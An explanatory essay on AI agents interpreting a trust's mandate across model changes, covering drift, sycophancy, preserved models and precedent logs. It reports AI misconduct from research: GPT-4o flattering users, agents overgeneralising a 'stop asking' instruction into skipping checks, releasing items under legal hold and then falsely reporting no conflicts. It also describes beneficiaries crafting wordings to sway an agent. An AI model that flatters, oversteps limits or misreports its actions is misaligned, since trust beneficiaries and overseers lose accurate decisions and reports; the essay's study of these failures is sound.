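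The theory needs more testing. Facchini developed it after collecting the data from the first two rounds, and has studied only one kind of case, in which the tendency is widespread and the provider controls the model. Thirteen months is also a short time to show that a tendency persists. If an estate holds a model's weights and runs them itself, Facchini expects an ordinary one-off audit to remain valid, since nobody else can change the model.

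### An agreeable update

In April 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o far more agreeable without changing its name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update, which reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April, made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

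Before release, the standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. By Sunday, after two days of watching usage and feedback, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

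This update went to the ChatGPT app, so an estate's agent pinned to a dated version would not normally have received it. But a similar change could come with any replacement, and an estate would be much slower to notice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and some were bound to complain about the flattery. After the grandmother's death, most of the people talking to her agent are asking it for money. A grandchild who wants a year of travel might mention that their grandmother always told them to see the world. An agreeable agent would accept the story and pay, and the grandchild would have no reason to report a fault.

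Suppose five grandchildren each ask for £8,000 a year for travel. The old agent, which approved 20% of requests, would pay them an average of £8,000 a year in total. An agreeable successor that approved 60% would pay them £24,000, which is more than the £16,000 that a £400,000 fund earns at 4%. The fund would start to shrink, leaving less for the youngest grandchildren, who are not yet old enough to ask.

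A cousin worried about the money might object, but only after seeing the payments. If the cousin then asked the agent whether it had been too generous, it might agree with that too, so its reading of "reasonable" would depend on who had spoken to it last.

An executor can test for this by sending the agent the same request, with the same facts, in two versions, one from a hopeful grandchild and one from a sceptical cousin. The difference between the two approval rates shows how far the agent defers to whoever is asking. If the difference grows after an update, the new model is more agreeable, even if no beneficiary has complained.

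An operator that trained its agents on beneficiaries' satisfaction ratings would make the problem worse by repeating OpenAI's mistake with users who have a financial interest in the answers.

### Recording the version and testing again

Facchini recommends that organisations use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and record which model answered each request. For an estate, the record of each decision should include the model name the agent requested, the name the server returned, the full prompt and the settings. The family should keep its own copy, because the provider's records may not go back far enough. When Facchini needed records from a year earlier, OpenAI's no longer covered that period, and a dispute over a trust could begin decades after a payment.

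The jump in Claude's answers shows that a model can change while its name stays the same. Some OpenAI responses also include a "system fingerprint", a code for the combination of weights, servers and settings that produced the reply. If the fingerprint differs, the executor knows that something has changed, but only a test can show whether the change affects the flat.

Facchini would therefore call for a new audit whenever a model's retirement is announced, its name is redirected or its fingerprint changes. The audit should cover both whether the agent pays and how much, because DeepSeek's bias moved from one to the other. The executor should collect the old agent's answers as soon as it starts work, because after a redirection like Google's, the old model is already unavailable by the time anyone reads the announcement. Running that first test twice, a few weeks apart, would also measure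 the noise.

Such a test is quick to run. Facchini's second run of 5,400 calls to Claude took just over an hour, and repeating forty practice requests a hundred times would take 4,000 calls. The family will need longer to decide whether the new answers are acceptable, so the executor should hold back large payments until they decide.

Providers may change how they serve a model without announcing it, which calls for tests on a fixed schedule or before any payment above a certain size. Facchini would also like regulators to require notice of changes, and providers to identify the exact model version in every response. A single family has little power to demand either, but a trust company that runs agents for thousands of estates might be able to negotiate both into its contract.

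## Frozen records: rules of interpretation, statements of intent and preserved models

Repeated tests can show a family that a new model interprets the clause about the flat differently, but not which interpretation the grandmother would have wanted. To judge that, they need a record that stays the same when the model changes. She could leave a statement of her purposes with some worked answers, a set of rules for interpreting the mandate, or a copy of the model whose interpretations she approved. The statement records what she wanted and the rules prescribe a method, while the copy preserves how one model interprets the mandate, which may differ from what she meant.

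### A letter of wishes with worked answers

Trust lawyers already have a document for stating purposes, the letter of wishes. In *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor*, the English judge Briggs (2008) described it as a way for a settlor to ask trustees, without binding them, to consider certain matters when they use their discretion. The case concerned a family trust whose real founder, Basil Dunning, had written such a letter, and three of the beneficiaries wanted to read it. Briggs saw two advantages in combining a broad trust with a letter. The trustees can respond to changes that the settlor could not foresee, and the settlor can keep frank remarks about the family out of the deed, which the beneficiaries have a right to inspect.

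A trustee has to consider a letter of wishes but can't simply obey it. Kennedys' *Letters of wishes in discretionary trusts* explains that trustees who blindly followed the settlor's wishes would give up a decision that the law requires them to make. A Jersey court called the letter an informal document that trustees are free to ignore, and a Bermuda judge held that the settlor's wishes could not replace all independent judgment. In practice, trustees often follow the settlor's wishes.

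Telling an AI agent to "take into account" a letter is vague, because one model may treat the letter as nearly decisive while another gives it little weight. The grandmother can reduce this vagueness by writing about particular cases. "I want my grandchildren to be independent" supports almost any answer about the flat. "Yes to £20,000 towards a first flat, because I helped my own children in that way, but no to the same sum towards a second" gives an answer, a reason and a limit. Pairs of similar cases with different answers are especially useful because they show where her answer changes.

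Charles Russell Speechlys, a law firm, notes that settlors can update their letters as their wishes and the family's circumstances change. Since the updates stop at her death, she should date each answer and include the prices she had in mind. Briggs considered a letter written at about the same time as the trust and left open whether later letters have the same status. If she keeps adding worked answers for ten years, she should ask her lawyer how to connect them to the deed.

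An agent that explains its decisions can also reveal what the letter says in confidence. If the grandmother wrote that one grandchild is careless with money, the agent might quote her when it refuses the year of travel. It would be safer to put the worked answers in a document the family may read, and her opinions of the family in another that only a human trustee sees.

### Directions on how to read

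No letter covers every request, so she may also want to prescribe a method, such as following the purpose of a clause where its words are unclear. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such directions make different models agree. The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude, a list of principles for training the model. One rule required a response to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five open models (two Qwen, two Gemma and one Llama) then read real conversations between users and a chatbot, and judged whether the chatbot's response complied with each rule.

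He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *q* of the readers answers yes, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

When all five readers agree, *H* is 0. A 4–1 split gives 0.72 bits and a 3–2 split gives 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 bit for an even split. Averages are hard to interpret because a single dissenter raises *H* to most of its maximum. An average of 0.59 could mean that about 60% of the conversations split the panel 3–2, or that about 80% split it 4–1.

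For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed most about a rule that a response must clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment. They split on 94% of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.81, which implies that roughly half of the conversations divided them 3–2. Judging a chatbot's responses is a different task from spending a trust's money, and these models were fairly small. But many of the rules are about as loose as "established in life", and the models were all given the same text.

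He and colleagues then gave the models twelve directions for interpreting the rules, based mostly on the canons of construction, the maxims that American judges use to interpret statutes. The table shows the average entropy for the five rules that had divided the panel most, tested on 5,000 conversations.

| Rule, shortened | No direction | Read literally | Read by purpose | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
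| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Assume little about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Most directions reduced disagreement, but none was best for every rule, and much disagreement always remained. Some directions also made the models disagree on cases where they had agreed. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the twelve directions removed more disagreement than it created.

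The direction that produces the most agreement among the models may be wrong for the grandmother. For two of the rules, that direction was "negative implication", which excludes anything a list leaves out. If her clause had given training and starting a business as examples of getting established, models following this direction might well agree to refuse the flat. She should first look for a direction that reproduces her own worked answers, and only then check how much the models agree under it.

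If the mandate doesn't include a direction on how to read it, the agent will follow the tendency of whichever model the operator is using at the time. Without a direction, all five models leaned towards broad readings overall, though to different degrees, and most of them leaned towards narrow readings on a few rules.

Instead of relying on a simple list of principles, Anthropic now tries to teach Claude the reasons for behaving in certain ways, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which replaced the list, requires any later guidance to be read in harmony with both the document's explicit statements and its underlying spirit. A family might copy that rule to decide how the deed and the letter fit together. The rule doesn't settle cases where the words and the spirit conflict, as they may over the flat. The grandmother can't revise her deed when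 that happens, as Anthropic can with its constitution.

### Rewriting a clause until readers agree

He and colleagues also tried rewording the rules. They trained a small model to propose new wordings, rewarding it for those that lowered the entropy and stayed close to the original text. For five rules, the average entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10 on conversations not used in the rewriting.

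He and colleagues showed this success only with a single Qwen model, which followed the twelve directions in turn. They did not test the new wordings on the five-model panel, and the two methods can give opposite results. The equality rule was the most stable of all 56 when one model read it in different ways, with an entropy of at most 0.03, yet it divided the panel more than any other. A grandmother who asks one model to imagine twelve trustees could therefore conclude that her clause is clear when models from other companies would interpret it differently.

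Rewriting a rule so that readers agree on how to apply it can also change its meaning. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the new version only forbade them to promote or condone these things. Most of the seven people who compared the two thought the meaning was the same, but a response that never mentions torture complies with the second version and arguably not with the first. A different rewriting method turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a requirement to include an original song or rhyme that promotes safe behaviour. Readers can easily agree on whether a response contains a song. He and colleagues acknowledge that less disagreement doesn't guarantee that a rule still expresses what its author intended.

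### Using a panel before death

The method is still useful while the principal can correct it. The grandmother could write forty requests and answer them herself before any model's answer can influence hers. Models from five providers would then read the clause and answer each request several times, so that random variation isn't mistaken for disagreement. Four of the forty results might look like this invented example, which counts each model's most common answer.

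| Request | Models for and against | Entropy | Her own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding course | 5–0 | 0 | Yes |
| Deposit on a first flat | 3–2 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Year of travel | 1–4 | 0.72 | No |
| Second degree for a well-paid grandchild of 45 | 5–0 | 0 | No |

The clause needs rewriting to cover the flat. When she adds "including a first home", all five models approve the deposit. Most of the models agree with her that the money shouldn't go on travel, but one disagrees, so some successor may pay for it. Adding one sentence to rule out holidays would reduce that risk.

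The request for a second degree is the more dangerous case. All five models approve it as education, so the entropy is zero and the clause looks sound, but she meant to help people who were starting out. Only comparing the models' answers with her own reveals the mistake. After adding an age limit, she should run all forty requests again, along with some new ones, because the phrase "a first home" may have led a model to pay for a holiday cottage or to stop helping with rent.

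She needn't remove every disagreement. If she left "reasonable" loose on purpose, a 3–2 split over an expensive course is what she should expect.

The panel also can't predict drift. Entropy measures how much the readers disagree on a single date, and it is the same whichever side has the majority. If five models approve the flat in 2027 and their five successors all refuse it in 2047, the entropy is zero both times.

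### Keeping the model that read it first

If later models are the problem, the family might prefer to keep the original one. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic made an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights, and promised to look for a way to preserve them if the company closes.

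Customers can't necessarily run a model that has been preserved. The grandchild's request to a retired Claude model would fail even with the weights safely stored. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. It has made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still use the model in the Claude app, and developers can request access. Anthropic chose it partly because many users were fond of it, and has not promised to do the same for other models. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised the original promise as going beyond anything at other AI laboratories, but thought the main thing still missing was practical access to old models.

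A family would be unwise to count on such access, because the promise gives an estate no right to use the model and governments can intervene. iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reports that Anthropic withdrew those models worldwide after a US export control order.

The alternative is a model with open weights, which the estate can download and keep. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary external drive. Running it takes much more expensive hardware, which the estate could rent for an afternoon when a request arrives. The estate would also have to store the software, settings and standing instructions, because changing them might change the model's answers. Someone should start the system once a year to check that it still works. A hash of the files, like those in Hu and Long's protocol, would show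 whether anybody had altered them.

No provider can retrain or withdraw this copy, but nobody will repair its weaknesses either. If the model is open, a beneficiary can study those weaknesses. The grandchild could download the same model, test five hundred versions of a letter about travel, and send the estate the one that worked. The operator can make this harder by reducing each request to a standard form, with the amount, purpose and recipient, before it reaches the model.

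The frozen model will also become less capable than newer models, and it is likely to repeat its mistakes. If in 2027 it overlooked the passage about her own children's homes, it will probably still overlook it in 2047.

The preserved model's knowledge of the world will be out of date too. If prices rise by 3% a year, a £30,000 deposit will be about £54,000 after twenty years, and a model whose price data stops at 2027 may treat that as extravagant. The operator can add a price index, the current tax rules and a description of whatever young people now study, but these additions cover only the changes that somebody thinks to mention. A human trustee learns about the rest by living through those twenty years, and keeps the flexibility that Briggs saw as an advantage of a broad trust with a letter.

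### Two answers from one frozen model

A frozen model can also give different answers to the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested this with 500 American federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one of argument for each side, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise it. Three models then each decided 20 times which side should win each case, using identical text and with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero.

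| Model | Questions on which it gave both answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

o1 itself gave both answers on 14 of the 50 questions that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tried, though its temperature could not be set to zero.

A single contrary answer was enough to count as instability. A model that favours one side 95% of the time will give at least one contrary answer in 20 runs about 64% of the time, so the figures include a good deal of mild wavering. The cases were also hard by design. Most requests to a trust would be easier, though the one about the flat probably would not be. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers from the same model found no unsound reasoning. The model had given different weight to the same arguments.

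Only 24 questions drew inconsistent answers from all three models, about twice as many as chance would produce, so most of the inconsistency was specific to individual models. A successor could therefore give inconsistent readings of a clause that the preserved model reads consistently.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could not inspect these systems, but suggest that a model's answers can vary at zero temperature because of the way servers do arithmetic. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If two possible next words are almost tied, that may be enough to change which one the model picks, and the rest of its argument builds on that word. An estate that ran its own copy on the same hardware, one request at a time, might well get the same answer every time.

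That would make the answer repeatable, but a small change in the wording could still reverse it. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 138 invented insurance disputes. In one, a driver's policy covers car accessories, and an accident damages the GPS unit. The researchers asked 15 models whether ordinary speakers of English would consider such a loss covered, and phrased the question in nine ways. Some versions swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", while others asked whether the model disagreed that the driver was covered. In 2,061 of the 2,070 dispute-model pairs, the nine versions produced both answers.

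The models behind that figure included GPT-2, several with eight billion weights or fewer, and some that had not been trained to follow instructions. A few of the questions would confuse even people, such as whether one disagrees that somebody is not covered. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same answer to all nine versions in only 5 of the 138 disputes, but it gave the same answer to at least seven versions in 125 of them. Even without the four most troublesome versions, answers were unanimous in only a third of all the combinations. Adding "not" to the statement put to the largest Llama model changed its rate of finding cover by 46 percentage points. Purushothama and colleagues warn that anyone with an interest in the outcome could go "prompt shopping" for the wording that suits them.

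Consistency wasn't a sign of good judgment either. Three of the models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question. After an adjustment that used the human answers, GPT-4's answers to that question correctly predicted what most people thought in 83% of the disputes. Always guessing "covered" would have been right in 61%.

Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be steadier. In Guo's peer-review audit, Claude Opus 5.5 hardly changed its verdicts when rerun, although a small change to the prompt could still make it more lenient. Peer review differs from legal interpretation, so an estate should test its own model on its own clause. It can't always rely on published tests, because the models they used may no longer be available. In October 2025, Anthropic retired the Claude version used in the 500-question study.

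A preserved model therefore needs a procedure for consulting it as well as a place to run. The operator could put each request to it a hundred times, in several wordings, and record how often it approves. A 70% approval rate for the flat would show the family that the model's answer was never certain.

### The old model as a witness

Someone must still decide what a 70% approval rate means for the grandchild. The new agent could make that decision using the old model's output as evidence, much as a trustee must consider a letter of wishes but not blindly follow it. Letting the old model decide would make its errors and outdated assumptions permanent, while if the family ignored it, there would be little point in having kept it.

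When the grandchild asks for the deposit, the new agent would first decide without seeing the old model's view, and record its decision. The operator would then show it the old model's approval rate and the strongest argument from its approvals, for example that the grandmother helped her own children to buy homes. The new agent would have to answer that argument, decide again and record the second decision. Comparing the two would show whether the old model's reading changed the new agent's decision.

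In Guo's exchange of critiques, Opus 5.5 accepted more than twice as many papers when it read the earlier version's critiques alongside them as when it read its own. This suggests that showing the new agent the old model's judgement might make a large difference. That would help if the new agent has become too strict, but a confident mistake the old model made in 2027 could also mislead a better interpreter in 2047. Giving the new agent the old model's hopeful argument for the flat and its sceptical argument against it would be a fairer test than giving it the approval alone.

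Requiring the new agent to explain its decisions would not be enough, because language models can write a plausible reason for almost any decision. The executor should check whether the reason rests on something in the mandate or the letter that the old model missed. If the new agent refuses the flat because the deed elsewhere limits gifts of property, its reading is probably an improvement. If it cites the same words as the old model but gives them less weight, the refusal looks like drift. The executor should also track how often the new agent departs from the old reading, and in which direction. If it departs in 30 requests out of 100, and all 30 departures are refusals, chance can't explain the pattern, so something systematic has changed.

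A witness with no access to the money is also a less attractive target. A grandchild who finds the perfect wording to sway the old model gains only an argument for a payment. It is also acceptable for the model to be slow, since it runs only when there is a request.

If the model is available only from a provider, its stored answers to practice requests, with their approval rates and reasons, will have to replace it once it is retired. The new agent can't ask the old model about new requests. If the old model approved a deposit on a flat and the grandchild wants to buy a share in a housing cooperative, the new agent has to decide for itself whether the two requests are alike.

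## Precedent logs: binding new decisions to old ones

A court deciding about the housing cooperative would look for earlier decisions on similar facts. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the rule of *stare decisis* requires judges to follow relevant earlier decisions, including some they disagree with. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) explains that lower courts follow higher ones and a court follows its own past decisions. But when the US Supreme Court overturned its own precedent on abortion in 2022, it called following precedent a norm but not "an inexorable command".

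An estate could copy this rule with a precedent log, a stored list of the agent's past decisions with their facts and reasons. For each later decision, the agent must follow the relevant entries or explain why the new request is different. When the provider replaces the model, the new model receives the log and is bound by the same rule. Hu and Long's protocol also stores past decisions, but it does not require later ones to follow them.

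### What an entry contains

Suppose that in 2031 a grandchild asks for £20,000 towards a first flat, and the agent pays. The entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry 9 |
|---|---|
| Clause | "reasonable costs of education and of getting established in life" |
| Facts | Grandchild aged 27, in work; first home, to live in, price £210,000; no earlier capital payments; fund of £400,000 |
| Decision | Pay £20,000 |
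| Reading | Getting "established in life" includes buying a first home to live in |
| Reasons | The deed recalls the grandmother helping her own children to buy homes; the payment is 5% of the fund |
| Left open | Second homes, homes to let, rent |
| Model | Version, prompt and settings; approved in 83 of 100 runs |
| Reviewer | The executor, 3 March 2031 |
| Status | Binding; no later entry limits or overrules it |

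The "left open" field exists because agents tend to write notes that are too broad. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied five Claude models doing small coding chores for a user who told them to stop asking for confirmation. The models then wrote notes for future sessions, and 93% of the 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction. One recorded that the user did not want to be asked before any action, including deletions. When two of the models carried their notes into simulated high-stakes tasks, they acted without the necessary check in 35% to 81% of runs, compared with almost none before. The original transcripts usually did less harm than the notes. An estate's agent could make the same mistake and, having paid for one flat, might record that the trust pays for property. The estate should therefore keep the original request and reply with each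 entry, and the reviewer should check that the reading is no broader than the decision required.

The status field saves later agents from working out whether an entry still applies. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,127 questions about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. The models tested had trouble telling useful legal sources from misleading ones, and the larger models were more easily misled by false authority. Today's best models may do better, but filling in the field takes almost no effort.

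### Finding, following, distinguishing and overruling

In 2044 a cousin asks for £25,000 to buy a share in a housing cooperative, which would give them the right to live in one of its flats. The agent now runs on a different model.

The operator's software first searches the log. It should look for entries with similar facts under the same clause, because a search for the word "cooperative" would miss entry 9. It should return the most similar refusals as well as the most similar approvals.

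The agent then finds that the reading in entry 9 covers the request, because the cousin is buying a first home to live in. The agent has to follow that reading even if its own model would have led it to take "established in life" to mean having a career. It can still find £25,000 unreasonable if the fund has shrunk, because that is adaptation.

To hold that the clause doesn't cover the share at all, the agent would have to distinguish entry 9, which means naming a fact that differs and explaining why it matters under the clause. The reasons for entry 9 don't depend on ownership, so it wouldn't be enough to point out that a cooperative share isn't ownership of a flat. The agent would have a much stronger reason to distinguish entry 9 if the cousin already owned a house elsewhere, because that entry doesn't decide whether the clause covers second homes.

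If the agent instead concludes that entry 9 was wrong from the start, it should say so and refer the question to whoever has the power to overrule an entry, rather than invent a distinction. An overruled entry stays in the log with its new status and the date, so the family can see when the reading changed and who changed it.

### How much past decisions settle

Caputo compares AI models to judges because both decide new cases by extending patterns in old ones. Past cases constrain the decision, but they often support more than one rule, as the grandmother's letters about the bakery and the sports car did. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a father who takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave. The son can't tell from the act alone which parts of it to copy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues that any two cases are alike and different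 in infinitely many ways, so a judge drawing an analogy needs some idea of which similarities matter.

Suppose the log shows that the agent paid for a coding course and a flat but refused to pay for a year of travel. These decisions fit equally well with the rule that the trust pays for steps towards independence and the rule that it pays for qualifications and property the grandchild will keep. Another grandchild now asks for living costs during an unpaid year with a theatre company. The old model used the first rule and would have paid, but its successor infers the second rule from the same entries and refuses. Interpretive drift has occurred even though the successor followed every precedent, because it interpreted the log differently.

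Human judges face this choice too. Hart thought that when rules and precedents don't settle a case, the judge has to balance competing interests. Ronald Dworkin, Hart's main critic, wanted the judge to choose, from the interpretations that fit the past cases, the one that best justifies the law morally. Either way, the judge's own values affect the result, and a new model may apply different values to the same log.

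The best reply is that a dense log leaves a new model much less room to reinterpret the deed. If a thousand possible rules fit the deed and each entry eliminates half of those that remain, only about one is left after ten entries. Real entries eliminate fewer, because ten decisions about deposits may all exclude the same rules and give no guidance on the theatre company. But the log will at least be densest on the subjects that grandchildren raise most often.

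A log also makes departures easier to see. The agent has to name the entry it is departing from and the fact that makes the new case different, and the executor can check both, whereas without a log the agent needs only a plausible reason to refuse. The executor can also count departures, as with a preserved model. If the old agent departed from one relevant entry in ten and its successor departs from four in ten, the interpretation has probably changed.

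The agent must also address the entries that count against its decision. Caputo reports Sunstein's criticism of *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed forced sterilisation. Justice Holmes drew an analogy with an earlier case, but in Sunstein's view he was reasoning from a broad idea of public welfare that he did not test against all the relevant precedents. An agent that can choose which entries to cite could justify almost any decision in the same way.

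Caputo concludes that principles and cases need each other, since cases give a principle its content and the principle shows which similarities between cases matter. An estate could take its principles from a statement of purpose that the grandmother finalized before her death.

### From case repositories to retrieved decisions

Feng and colleagues proposed a store of precedents for AI systems in *Case Repositories* (2023), with funding from OpenAI. As Caputo describes the method, they started with legal questions from Reddit and existing case studies. Legal experts said which of several AI responses they preferred and which facts, such as the user's age, would have changed their minds. A language model then varied those facts to generate new cases, and members of the public judged responses to the new cases.

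Caputo objects that letting experts choose the features excludes other people's views. That matters less for an estate, where the aim is to capture one person's view. The grandmother could choose the features herself, such as the grandchild's age and earlier payments, when she writes her worked answers. Those answers would be the first entries in the log.

When Caputo wrote, nobody had yet trained a model on such a repository. Later researchers instead gave models past cases to read when making a decision. Chen and Zhang did this in 2025 and found that precedents led to more accurate decisions than general rules in most of the communities they studied. Yao, Yang and colleagues separated the effect of a past case's facts from that of its recorded decision in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (2026). Their task, deciding refunds and claims under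 a written policy, is fairly close to a trustee's.

In one example, a customer who had played a computer game for three hours wanted a refund after an update removed its online mode. The policy guaranteed refunds only for less than two hours' play and left other cases to discretion. Yao and colleagues showed the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash three past cases nearly identical to this request. With "deny" recorded on all three, the model approved the refund in none of six runs. When they changed only those recorded decisions to "approve", it approved the refund in all six.

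They repeated this with 65 borderline requests under nine policies. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved.

| Decisions recorded on the past cases | Past facts support approval | Past facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by about 42 percentage points on average. The facts of strong past requests lowered it, perhaps because a borderline request looks weak beside them. DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the requests when it saw no past cases but only 44.1% when it saw three correctly recorded approvals. The facts lowered approvals by about as much on requests that human annotators would have approved, so the drop wasn't simply a correction of lenient decisions.

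An accurate log could therefore harm some beneficiaries. If entry 9 describes a grandchild with a steady job and a modest flat, a cousin with irregular work might do worse than if the log were empty, even though the grandmother would have helped both.

The recorded decisions also had much less influence when the past cases were less similar to the new request. Changing those decisions moved approvals by 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request, but by only 9 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. A log may therefore keep a new model consistent with past decisions on flats but have little effect on its decision about the housing cooperative.

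Recorded decisions shifted all three models that Yao and colleagues tested in the same direction, which is encouraging for a log that must still work after the model is replaced. But on one set of policies the shift was 54 points for DeepSeek and about 31 for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, so some successors would follow the log more closely than others. A tester can measure the benefit by comparing the old and new agents with and without the log. If the new model approves the flat 25 points less often than the old one without the log, and only 5 points less often with it, the log has removed most of the drift.

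### A correct decision that leads to a wrong one

An agent can also follow a precedent too readily. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 13 open-weight models from nine developers, all small enough to run on one graphics processor. Each model worked through a queue of ten requests from another AI system, such as to delete files or pay refunds, and had to withhold restricted items, such as files under a legal hold.

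Tian and colleagues built the queues in pairs that differed only in the third item, which was ordinary in one queue and a look-alike in the other. The look-alike carried the same kind of restriction as the seventh item, but an authority had lifted that restriction, so releasing the look-alike was correct. The seventh item was still restricted in both queues. Any difference in how often the model wrongly released it must come from the third item. The safe rate is the percentage of runs in which the model did not release the seventh item.

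| Model | Safe rate after an ordinary item | Safe rate after a look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning (most affected) | 94.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.0% | 69.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 77.6% | 67.2% |
| Seed-OSS-36B (least affected) | 100.0% | 99.7% |

To find the cause, Tian and colleagues took runs in which the model had released the look-alike. They changed only that action in its history, to a skip or a question to the user, then had the model decide the seventh item again. The new decision tended to match the altered action. Changing the action on an ordinary item to a skip had only about a fifth as much effect. The models were apparently repeating what they had done with a similar item instead of checking the new one.

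This problem got worse the more closely the earlier case resembled the new one. In one test, Qwen3.5-4B was supposed to withhold a $2,400 refund that lacked a manager's approval. It paid the refund in 14% of runs after correctly paying an approved refund of $210, and in 56% when the approved refund was $2,150.

Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. It worked better than restating the rule wherever Tian and colleagues compared the two. They point out that a status field gives the model the answer, so the result shows where the failure occurs but not how to fix it.

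An estate can still use the result when it designs its log entries. Suppose the deed requires the executor's written consent for payments above £30,000. The agent correctly pays one grandchild £35,000 with consent, and then another asks for the same sum without it. Because the requests look almost identical, the agent may copy the first decision. The log should therefore state the condition that made the first payment proper, and the form for every new request should have a field for that condition, which here would read "executor's consent: none". The operator's software can fill in the field from the documents before the agent sees any precedent. For a rule this clear, the software could simply block the payment.

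Correct approvals made wrong releases more likely here, but in Yao and colleagues' experiment they made models less likely to approve borderline requests. This may be because Tian and colleagues' models were continuing a series of their own actions, while Yao and colleagues' models were comparing a request with cases from a database. When Tian and colleagues rewrote the handling of the look-alike as someone else's record, most of the effect disappeared in six of seven models, though this did not carry over to a new task involving timesheets. It would be sensible to start a fresh session for each request and present the log as a record of past cases rather than as the agent's own earlier turns.

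The experiment used small models, mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and a leading model would probably notice the missing consent more often. The tasks were invented and ran in single sessions, whereas requests to a trust arrive months apart. Every restricted item also had a right answer, unlike the question about the flat. Further training restored the safe rate to nearly 100% in eleven of the models, but an estate would have to repeat that training each time it replaced the agent.

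### Early errors

The first decision on a subject has the most influence, because no earlier entry constrains it and later agents must follow it. If the agent would approve a deposit 70% of the time and decides on a single run, the first entry has a 30% chance of being a refusal. Every successor would then have to follow a decision that the first agent usually wouldn't have made. Running the request a hundred times and recording the majority decision makes this extremely unlikely.

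Another safeguard comes from the civil-law doctrine of *jurisprudence constante*, which Caputo mentions in passing. Under this doctrine, precedent gains force only after a long series of similar decisions. An estate could likewise treat a log entry as provisional until several later decisions agree with it. The agent would have to make those decisions without seeing the entry, because otherwise their agreement would prove little.

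Neither safeguard catches a misreading that the model makes every time. Yao and colleagues had a second model decide each stored case again from its facts, and showed its answer in place of the recorded one. To test this, they reversed the quarter of stored decisions that the search was most likely to return. The errors shifted new decisions by about 40 points when the recorded answers were shown, and by 5 to 10 points when the second model's answers were shown instead. But the second model also made mistakes, and the method missed its target on the measure they had chosen in advance, which counted those mistakes.

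This method has a worse defect for an estate, because a new model that decides the old cases again replaces the old readings with its own, which is the drift the log is supposed to prevent. The new model could still flag the entries it would decide differently, so that a person can judge whether the entry or the model is wrong. Until someone does, following a flagged entry at least treats the cousins alike.

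### Reasons that did not produce the decision

Later agents rely on the recorded reasons to see which facts mattered, but an agent's account of its own decision can be false. In one of Tian and colleagues' runs, Qwen3.5-9B correctly paid a $2,150 refund that a manager had approved, then wrongly paid a $2,400 refund without approval. Its closing summary listed both as approved by a manager. In the paired run, where the third item was ordinary, the same model noticed that the $2,400 refund lacked approval and asked the user what to do. Another model deleted a file under a legal hold and then reported "No legal hold conflicts encountered".

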